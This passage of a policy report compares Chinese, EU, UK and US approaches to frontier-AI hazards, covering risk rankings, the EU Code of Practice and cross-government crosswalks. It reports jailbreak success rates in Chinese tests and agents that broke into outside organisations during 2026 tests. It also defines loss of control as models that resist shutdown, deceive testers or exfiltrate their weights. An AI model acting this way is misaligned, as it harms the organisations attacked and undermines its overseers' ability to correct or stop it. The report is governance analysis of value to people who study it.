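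The trend since then has been worse. Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July the group launched a second version of the monitor, and in August it announced that the indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Changes to the monitor could explain some of that jump, so the earlier and later figures may not be comparable.

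The think tank closest to government takes a cooler view of loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry and helps to set national standards. In a report of November 2025, described in AI Safety in China, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

- Dangers with grave consequences that already appear in current systems get high priority.
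- Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.
- Loss of control over a future general AI gets "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very great but is unlikely in the near term.

CAICT judged loss of control unlikely in the near term and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. It didn't discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised the newsletter's editors because the academy's president had spoken publicly about the importance of such weapons. The AI Safety Governance Framework lists nearly thirty hazards without ranking them, whereas CAICT ranks hazards and gives reasons that others could dispute. The incidents of summer 2026 have undermined its judgement about loss of control more than any other part of its assessment.

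CAICT, a Chinese state institute, put far more effort into hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. Models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests when testers used advanced methods to bypass safeguards, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests for harmful changes to existing code. Two months earlier, the US agency CAISI had independently reached a similar conclusion, finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak.

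The table compares what these efforts covered. Nobody in it tested for nuclear or radiological dangers.

| Work | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab, February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concordia AI's monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAICT's tests of coding models, November 2025 | No | Yes | No |

Chinese companies have begun to take part. Concordia and Z.ai jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in stages during the summer, and AI Safety in China reported in October that Moonshot had limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These steps are voluntary, but they matter more than most because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

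Much of this evidence comes through Concordia AI, which publishes the main English-language newsletter on Chinese AI safety, runs the monitor, and helped to write the methods of both Shanghai AI Lab and Z.ai. Its stated mission is to prepare the world for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It does report facts that don't fit that mission, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, but foreign readers who rely on it will mainly see the part of China that cares most about these dangers.

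### Priority or diplomacy?

Sceptics can point to the framework itself. According to the introduction to version 1.0, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the framework's purpose is to implement Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. Every version has come with an official English text. Version 3.0 also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as an authoritative platform for international work, and lists the grievance about export controls among safety risks.

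China's conduct in earlier talks adds to the doubts. The US and China held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, and foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said Beijing had used the talks under Biden mainly "to gather information about the United States". ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that engagement would give Beijing cover to object to export controls. The supply-chain item in version 3.0 is the kind of objection they mean.

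The diplomatic explanation doesn't account for most of the document, however. Its paragraphs on corrupted agent memory and the quality of synthetic training data are useful to engineers and standards committees, not diplomats. TC260 publishes the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, so the release of version 3.0 shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer observe that in 2025, a week after that year's release, China took a different proposal to the United Nations, a vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. They conclude that the framework is mainly for the Chinese bureaucracy.

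Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests a more bureaucratic motive. On this account, the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy at home, and will probably leave foreign affairs to the new cooperation organisation. A regulator that wants to stay in charge of a technology has an incentive to list every danger the technology might pose. The framework would then serve a domestic purpose, but not every danger it lists would necessarily be a priority.

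The best reason to take the framework seriously is that TC260 and the CAC have turned earlier versions into rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and within a year the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. Version 2.0 also raised the danger of emotional dependence on human-like AI, and binding measures on companion chatbots followed seven months later, though they may have been in preparation anyway.

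But only some framework items have become rules. Those on labels and companion chatbots are close to what the CAC already regulated, which was content and services offered to the public. TC260 left its 2024 advice on deception, self-copying and weapons out of the 2025 standard for chatbots. The record is therefore good evidence that the grading scheme will become a rule, but much weaker evidence that Chinese developers will ever have to test whether their models help with biological weapons.

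Agents are the most likely link between the two. In April 2026 TC260 published six priorities for AI standards, including agent safety and the grading of AI applications, but nothing specific to weapons. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report from around the same time that proposed eight standards on agents. Most of the report concerns everyday failures, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. It also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are the beginnings of a rule against loss of control, even if the drafters had everyday failures in mind.

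A standards group set up this spring may push in the same direction. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and a state body that evaluates information security. This puts the people who run the frontier tests close to those who write the standards. At the group's first meeting on 31 March, according to AI Safety in China, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

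Officials admit that China's capacity for testing is still limited. In state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in the same report that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out follow-up and spot checks. This is a sensible design, and more demanding than letting three managers sign off a company's own report, but the framework can't require anyone to adopt it.

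China's top leaders are clearly paying more attention to these dangers. In July 2026 Xi mentioned loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he is known to have done so about AI specifically. DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that this shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. The strongest hint that it might is Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks". Two of the framework's three groups use the same terms, which suggests that its vocabulary has reached the leadership. In September the CAC itself flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, as AI Safety in China reported a few days before version 3.0 came out.

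An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May that Chinese leaders had put the subject on the table but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Many people in China's AI industry had more immediate concerns, such as American chip restrictions, the filing of models, content rules and copyright, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. These priorities are unsurprising, since a company can lose its main product over a model's political answer but faces no check on whether the model can hack.

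China's concern about these dangers looks genuine, but it ranks well below its concern about political content and varies by danger. Hacking ranks highest of the three. CAICT tests for it, version 3.0 gives it its own section, and ordinary Chinese companies are among the potential victims. Loss of control has risen fastest, from one item in 2024 to a governing principle, an appendix on agents and a line in a speech by Xi. The evidence of concern is weakest for weapons. Version 2.0 has a strong passage on them and researchers have done some testing, but there is very little from the state beyond chemicals and the CAC's recent mention of biology.

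Some Chinese lawyers want a duty with penalties, which would change that ranking. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the legal power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou proposes adding this power after a general AI law is passed, and acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs one. The government announced plans for such a law in 2023, but by late 2025 the legislature no longer treated it as urgent, and in October 2026 experts were still circulating their own drafts.

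## What does the EU mean by systemic risk, and where do rights come in?

The EU already has a general AI law, while Chinese lawyers are still drafting one. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, came into force in August 2024. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter. Most of the Act regulates what people use AI for. A shorter chapter regulates the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and the term "systemic risk" applies to these models. The usual claim that the EU puts rights first is accurate for the rules on uses but much less so for the rules on models.

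### The rules on uses

The AI Act grades uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the same program can face heavy duties in one use and none in another. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes four tiers. The table adds the dates that now apply.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date |
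|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring, systems that manipulate vulnerable people | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit, biometric identification, critical infrastructure, medical diagnosis | Risk management, sound data, human oversight and a check before sale | December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI or its products | August 2026 |
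| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Few duties or none | |

The Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, are for banned uses, most of which harm people's rights. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent. Judged by its penalties, this part of the Act does put rights first.

But the high-risk duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for hiring and the other listed uses by 16 months when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to take effect. Legislators explained in its preamble that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. Other sources support both explanations. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies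 for the EU AI Act Compliance*, note that the full set of standards was still missing after its deadline. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervision, which were due in August 2025.

The same law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A company breaks it by selling a system intended for this purpose, or one without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result. The maker of an ordinary image generator with weak filters could therefore be liable. The Omnibus was not a general retreat from rights. Legislators acted quickly against an abuse with obvious victims and gave companies more time on harms that are harder to see,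 such as a scoring system that marks some groups down.

### What makes a risk systemic

The Act's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build products on the model and to their customers. The idea resembles systemic risk in finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others, because a flaw in one widely used model could turn up in thousands of products at once.

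The definition therefore puts rights on equal terms with public health and security. But a threat to rights also has to meet the other conditions, and "specific to" is the difficult one to meet. Employers and landlords discriminated long before large models existed, so a developer can argue that discrimination is not a risk specific to frontier AI.

Legislators needed a simple way to decide which models to cover. The current classification rule, the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

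According to the Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and its systemic risk. Computing power predicts general ability fairly well but predicts narrow dangers poorly. A small model trained on the DNA of viruses could be more dangerous than a huge chatbot and still fall below the threshold, which is why Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for biological models. In the EU, such a model would come under the systemic-risk rules only if it counted as general-purpose and the Commission decided to include it.

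Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties under Article 55 of the Act. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article doesn't list the hazards they must test for.

### The Code of Practice

That list is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter. Yoshua Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, whose paper on open problems in risk management criticises capability thresholds, was one of the vice-chairs. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose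 models more widely.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties, but the safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive proof. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Meta still has all the duties in the Act and must show in another way that it meets them.

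A signatory finds its systemic risks in four steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, starting from the five kinds of harm in the legal definition. The chapter's many examples include major accidents, privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, democratic processes, concentration of power and even the welfare of animals.
2. It examines each risk on the list. The three conditions in the legal definition are essential. Other features count towards a risk being systemic, for example if it grows with the model's capabilities or its number of users, moves faster than people can respond, or is hard to reverse.
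3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks that the chapter always treats as systemic, whatever the company concluded in the third step.

The table gives the four compulsory risks with the core of each definition.

| Risk | Definition in the code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" |
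| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions |

For every risk on its final list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then compares the result with limits set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must finish this process before it puts the model on the market, and it must report to the AI Office on what it did. The company sets the limits itself, much as Chinese companies write their own test questions, but the AI Office can see those limits in an unredacted document.

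The code defines loss of control and also addresses it in its security rules. The glossary lists AI models, which might copy their own weights out of storage, among the "insider threats" that a company's security has to take into account, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

The ransomware attack on the hospital fits the definition of cyber offence reasonably well. An attack on one hospital is hardly "large-scale", but a hospital is a critical system, and the model made the attack easier for the gang. A developer that signed the code would have to test its model for this skill before release, whereas California's law probably would not cover the attack.

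Harmful manipulation is the compulsory risk most closely related to rights. Its definition mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including "exploitation based on protected characteristics" such as ethnicity or disability. The definition is about methods of influence, whereas the Chinese content rules are mostly about messages. A model that is very good at persuading voters would be a concern under the code whichever party it favoured.

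Other threats to rights can still count as systemic if a company finds them in its own search, and the code gives signatories reason to look. The chapter's examples of harm include harm to non-discrimination and privacy. Among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, it lists "discriminatory bias" and disregard for fundamental rights. It also lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of rights.

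In practice the leading companies weren't looking in the documents that matter. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the code with the safety frameworks in which companies set out the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards. As it describes them, none of the frameworks tracked discrimination:

- Anthropic gave priority to CBRN weapons and AI that does AI research by itself, and was still studying cyber operations.
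- OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It reserved "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Google DeepMind covered CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and, on an exploratory basis, misaligned models.
- Meta gave priority to cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.
- xAI covered malicious use and loss of control.

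Under OpenAI's definition, unfairness in hiring would count as severe only if its economic cost were enormous. Companies test models for bias and sometimes publish the results, but a bad score would not have triggered anything under these frameworks.

Manipulation was also missing from most of them. Anthropic had considered it and concluded that it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The code therefore went beyond what companies were already doing, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also points out. It added manipulation to their compulsory work but left discrimination to their own judgement.

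### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a group of European hospitals buys a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. A small software company built it on a frontier model from a large American developer. The program scores applicants with foreign-sounding names lower than equally qualified applicants with local names.

Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software company will have to run a documented risk management system, examine its data for bias and make sure people can oversee the rankings. It will also have to assess the program against the Act's requirements before selling it. It can do this itself, because biometric systems are the only listed uses for which the Act may require an outside body.

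These duties start on 2 December 2027. If the software company launches the program before then, it can keep selling copies without complying until it significantly changes the design. This gives a company with a biased product a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. A program launched early for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

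Until the duties apply, the rejected nurses can rely on European equality law, which already forbids employers from discriminating by ethnic origin. But a nurse would first have to suspect the program and then find evidence. The Digital Omnibus makes evidence a little easier to get by letting the software company and the hospitals, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. The hospitals don't have to look, and the software company will have to only once the high-risk duties apply to its program.

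The American developer must follow the rules on models. If it signed the code, it has to consider non-discrimination when it lists possible risks. It then has to decide whether biased hiring is a systemic risk of its model, and it could defend either answer.

One argument for calling hiring bias systemic is that if thousands of employers use tools built on the same model, the same bias could shut the same people out of job after job, which a single prejudiced manager couldn't do. Another is that employers trust these tools with hiring decisions only because the models have become capable enough to read a CV and conduct an interview. The arguments against are that much simpler software has discriminated too, that bias doesn't obviously grow with capability, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the software company set up its program.

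If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it has to test for it, perhaps by giving the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. It must also set a limit on the gap between the scores and fix the model if the gap is wider. If the developer decides that the risk is not systemic, the code requires nothing more on that risk. But it must always treat the risk that the model can write ransomware as systemic.

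Supervision is split as well. National authorities will oversee the software company, and the AI Office oversees the developer, so an authority that found the bias in the program would have to persuade the AI Office to look for its source in the model. If one company had made both the model and the program, the Omnibus would generally put both under the AI Office.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

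The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) named six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped automated research as a separate item but kept large-scale illegal discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) cut the compulsory list to the present four and moved discrimination to a second list of risks for companies to consider.

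In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected that companies would focus so much on the draft's categories that they would put too few resources into risks with better recent evidence. It also warned that companies might handle those risks badly by testing a model without considering its context. This second point partly supports taking discrimination out, since the bias in the hiring program depends heavily on context.

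After the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that companies could now treat risks to rights and democracy as optional. Civil society groups made the same complaint. The final code partly addresses it. Signatories must carry out the wider search for risks, and non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on, but they decide which risks the search identifies.

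The final chapter also explains why the drafters chose the four risks. They applied the legal definition, which requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and took account of "international approaches". They added that other EU laws complement the chapter. The argument from the definition is the strongest, because the danger from a model that helps to make a virus clearly grows as models improve, and it's much less clear that the danger from bias does.

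The drafters' appeal to international approaches is weak. They cite recital 110, in the Act's preamble, which describes the risks those approaches have identified. The recital lists harmful bias and discrimination as well as CBRN, cyber capabilities, control and self-replication. Discrimination and fundamental rights are also two of the 13 categories in a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues, which Irigoyen and colleagues summarise.

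Relying on other laws was reasonable in July 2025, when the high-risk duties for hiring were only a year away. The Omnibus has since created a 16-month gap in which neither the code nor the high-risk rules require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias. The drafters could not have known this, but it is a good reason to revisit their choice.

### The first use of the new powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. Through it, the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also demand documents and order changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must provide access,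 how the Commission chooses independent experts and how a company can reply to its findings. Britain's AISI has none of these powers and depends on the companies' consent.

The AI Office has a very small staff for its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

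On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU.

The office soon focused on the agents that had attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, Gao reports. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict,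 withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Brussels had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

On 9 October the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission's website. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people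 use models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Formal proceedings may come next. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that they could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

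The first cases under the rules on models would therefore concern hacking and loss of control, which also dominate testing in Britain. Hacking dominates testing in the United States too. The Commission didn't choose the incidents, and it would look absurd if it ignored them. But it could choose where to assign a few dozen evaluators, and there is no sign of a comparable case about a model's effect on rights.

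The cases may fail on a point of law. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this includes an agent loose on the internet. That argument is a little strained, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials and these were accidents.

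The code gives the Commission a better argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and signatories accept that they should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can fine a company over a model it sells in Europe, but not if the model breaks into somebody else's computers during a test before it goes on sale.

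## Do the four lists name the same hazards?

Hacking by AI agents prompted the EU's first enforcement steps, and it is the subject of the classified American benchmark and of most of what Britain's testers published in 2026. On that evidence, the governments seem to share a list of hazards. Several groups of researchers have checked for such agreement by sorting the contents of official documents into categories and seeing which recur. Their results differ widely, mainly because they divided up the risks differently and chose different documents.

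### Counting the overlap

The most detailed count is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues. They read eight government documents line by line (two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China), along with 16 usage policies from nine AI companies. They noted every risk that a document mentioned explicitly, merged those that differed only in wording, and sorted the results into 314 specific risks under 45 categories, 16 broader groups and four top-level headings. "Harassment", for example, is a category with 11 specific risks, including bullying, trolling and publishing someone's private details.

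The researchers found 23 of the 45 categories in the EU's documents, 23 in China's and 20 in the American one, although they also give the American figure as 16. They report that all three governments share seven categories, but they list ten: automated decisions, unsafe autonomous systems, advice in regulated fields such as medicine, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, privacy violations, sensitive data, discrimination, and other crimes.

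Weapons and cyberattacks are missing from the ten categories, unless they count as "other crimes". The closest category to loss of control is the one for unsafe autonomous systems, which covers uses such as running industrial controls without a person in charge. These gaps arise partly because Zeng and colleagues left out the companies' safety frameworks, which deal with biological and cyber dangers. They wanted rules on users that they could compare with legal prohibitions. They also seem to have missed part of the American document, President Biden's 2023 order. It listed powerful cyberattacks as one of its three examples of danger, but their summary of the order omits the group for computer security.

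A category could also get onto the list without being legally binding, since only seven carried mandatory requirements under the EU's AI Act. Many of the others came from its recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose.

The count is out of date, especially the American part, which rested entirely on Biden's revoked order. Without that order there is no American list to compare, so no category is common to all three. Using Trump's 2026 order instead would add hacking, which was not among the ten. The EU had not yet drafted its code for general-purpose models when the researchers did their work, and it has since postponed most of the high-risk duties. The Chinese part is the most current, because China replaced its 2024 testing requirements in 2025 but kept the same 31 risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark for models, uses the same taxonomy, so anyone who uses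 it is still testing partly against a revoked order.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared what documents meant as well as what they mentioned. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, from laws to company white papers, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

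| Agreement between the US and China | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works, unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions, discrimination, models that people can't interpret, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Agreement is strong on ordinary product quality and moderate on dangerous capabilities, where it varies widely from one capability to another. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical and biological weapons, some on hacking, and much less on persuasion and on models that evade human control, which American documents discussed far more often.

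Privacy is the most surprising result, because Zeng and colleagues had put it among the categories that all three governments share. Both findings can be true, since a document that forbids data leaks counts as mentioning privacy even if its drafters have a different idea of who might be spying on whom. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out China's Personal Information Protection Law because it isn't about AI, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden some agreement.

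Their grades are judgements, with no statistical check of how often the graders agreed before discussing them. The researchers note that the American side again relied heavily on Biden's order. The main evidence of official Chinese concern about chemical and biological weapons was the 2024 advice to chatbot providers, which the 2025 standard dropped. But the white papers and draft laws they sampled are weaker evidence of Chinese policy than TC260's later frameworks, so a new comparison might find more agreement on loss of control.

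The disagreement over privacy illustrates a general problem with counting, which is that the result depends on how finely risks are divided. Almost any two governments agree when there are 16 categories, but hardly any do when there are 314. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a study of the AI Act's high-risk rules, declines to compare the Act with existing lists of AI risks because the Act doesn't spell out which sources of risk companies must address. The study argues that until somebody extracts them, both the choice of list and the fineness of the matching are arbitrary.

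Computers can look for patterns in the words of policies, which avoids sorting by hand. Wang, Zhang, Xiao and Liang (2025) ran a structural topic model on 139 AI policies from China, the EU and the United States. A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents, and a structural one also estimates how the weight of each group varies with factors such as which government wrote the document. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), the model found 13 topics under three themes. China put most emphasis on research and applications, the EU on social impact, and the United States on the role of government.

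None of these three themes is a hazard. The method measures how much governments write about a subject, so a long plan for funding laboratories outweighs a one-line ban. That may be why China, which checks chatbots before release, appears mainly interested in using AI. Kurtz and Krawiecka believe the result confirms a deep philosophical divide, but it could also come from differences in the kinds of document each government publishes.

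None of these studies covers the United Kingdom, the American order of June 2026, or the third version of China's safety framework.

### Three hazards, four governments

The table below is a crosswalk, which matches the categories of one list to those of another. It uses the documents in force in December 2026 and covers three hazards that all four governments mention in some form: cyberattacks that use AI, loss of control, and the manipulation of people or public opinion. The American rows cover only the federal government.

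| Hazard | Government | What it covers | Who is protected | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US | A model's ability to hack, whoever directs it | Federal networks and critical infrastructure | Agencies only. Developers choose whether to hand over models |
| | UK | A model's ability to find flaws and attack simulated networks | Companies and public services | No |
| | China | Malicious code as illegal output. The framework adds attacks that an agent starts by itself | Networks, national security and the public | The rule on output binds providers. The framework doesn't |
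| | EU | Help with "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Critical systems and the public | Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks. The code that names this one is voluntary |
| Loss of control | US | "Controllable" systems for defence and intelligence agencies. Nothing on models for the public | The agencies that use them | Agencies only |
| | UK | Models that copy themselves or hide their abilities, and progress that outruns oversight | People in general | No |
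| | China | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or take resources, and AI beyond human reach | People in general | No |
| | EU | People losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The public | As for cyberattack |
| Manipulation | US | Foreign governments' narratives and "ideological biases" in a model's answers | Federal agencies and the national interest | The ban on buying biased models binds agencies |
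| | UK | Chatbots that persuade voters or make users emotionally dependent | Voters and users | No |
| | China | Influence on public opinion, and services that make users dependent or push them into harmful decisions | The state and social order, and users, especially children | Yes |
| | EU | Systems that manipulate people, and models that distort beliefs on a large scale | Individuals and democratic processes | The ban on manipulative systems does. The code is voluntary |

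The texts bind AI companies in five of the twelve cells, all Chinese or European. This fits the comparison in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026), where the EU acts before harm happens, China requires registration, and the United States relies on sector regulators who respond afterward. California and New York are American exceptions, since their laws require large developers to plan for models that evade control.

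The four lists match best on cyberattacks. All four governments describe something close to the gang's attack on the hospital, although the American and British texts cover what the model can do and the binding Chinese rule covers what it writes. This difference matters if the gang downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines. The Chinese rules for public services would not apply, because there would be no service, and the American review framework excludes open models. The EU's duties would still apply to the developer if the model were capable enough, and Britain's testers have examined one open-weight model, Kimi K3, after its release.

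The UK, China and the EU describe loss of control in fairly similar terms, but only the EU requires companies to address it. China and the EU both enforce rules on manipulation, but they disagree about whom the rules should protect.

### Losing control of what?

In the second version of China's framework, "loss of control" over weapons knowledge meant proliferation, the spread of that knowledge to more people. Someone filling in the table by matching phrases would wrongly put it beside the EU's definition. The remedies also differ, since filtering training data and refusing certain questions can limit proliferation but would not help anyone switch off a model that resists being shut down.

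Chinese institutions can make the distinction when they write for an international audience. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the loss of control over highly autonomous systems separately from the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, and China's CAICT and the British Standards Institution were among the contributors. The report still splits proliferation between two categories. It puts access to dangerous knowledge under "misuse and criminal risks", with fraud and hacking, and the spread of dangerous capabilities under "catastrophic and existential risks". The researchers acknowledge that a single incident often involves several of their categories.

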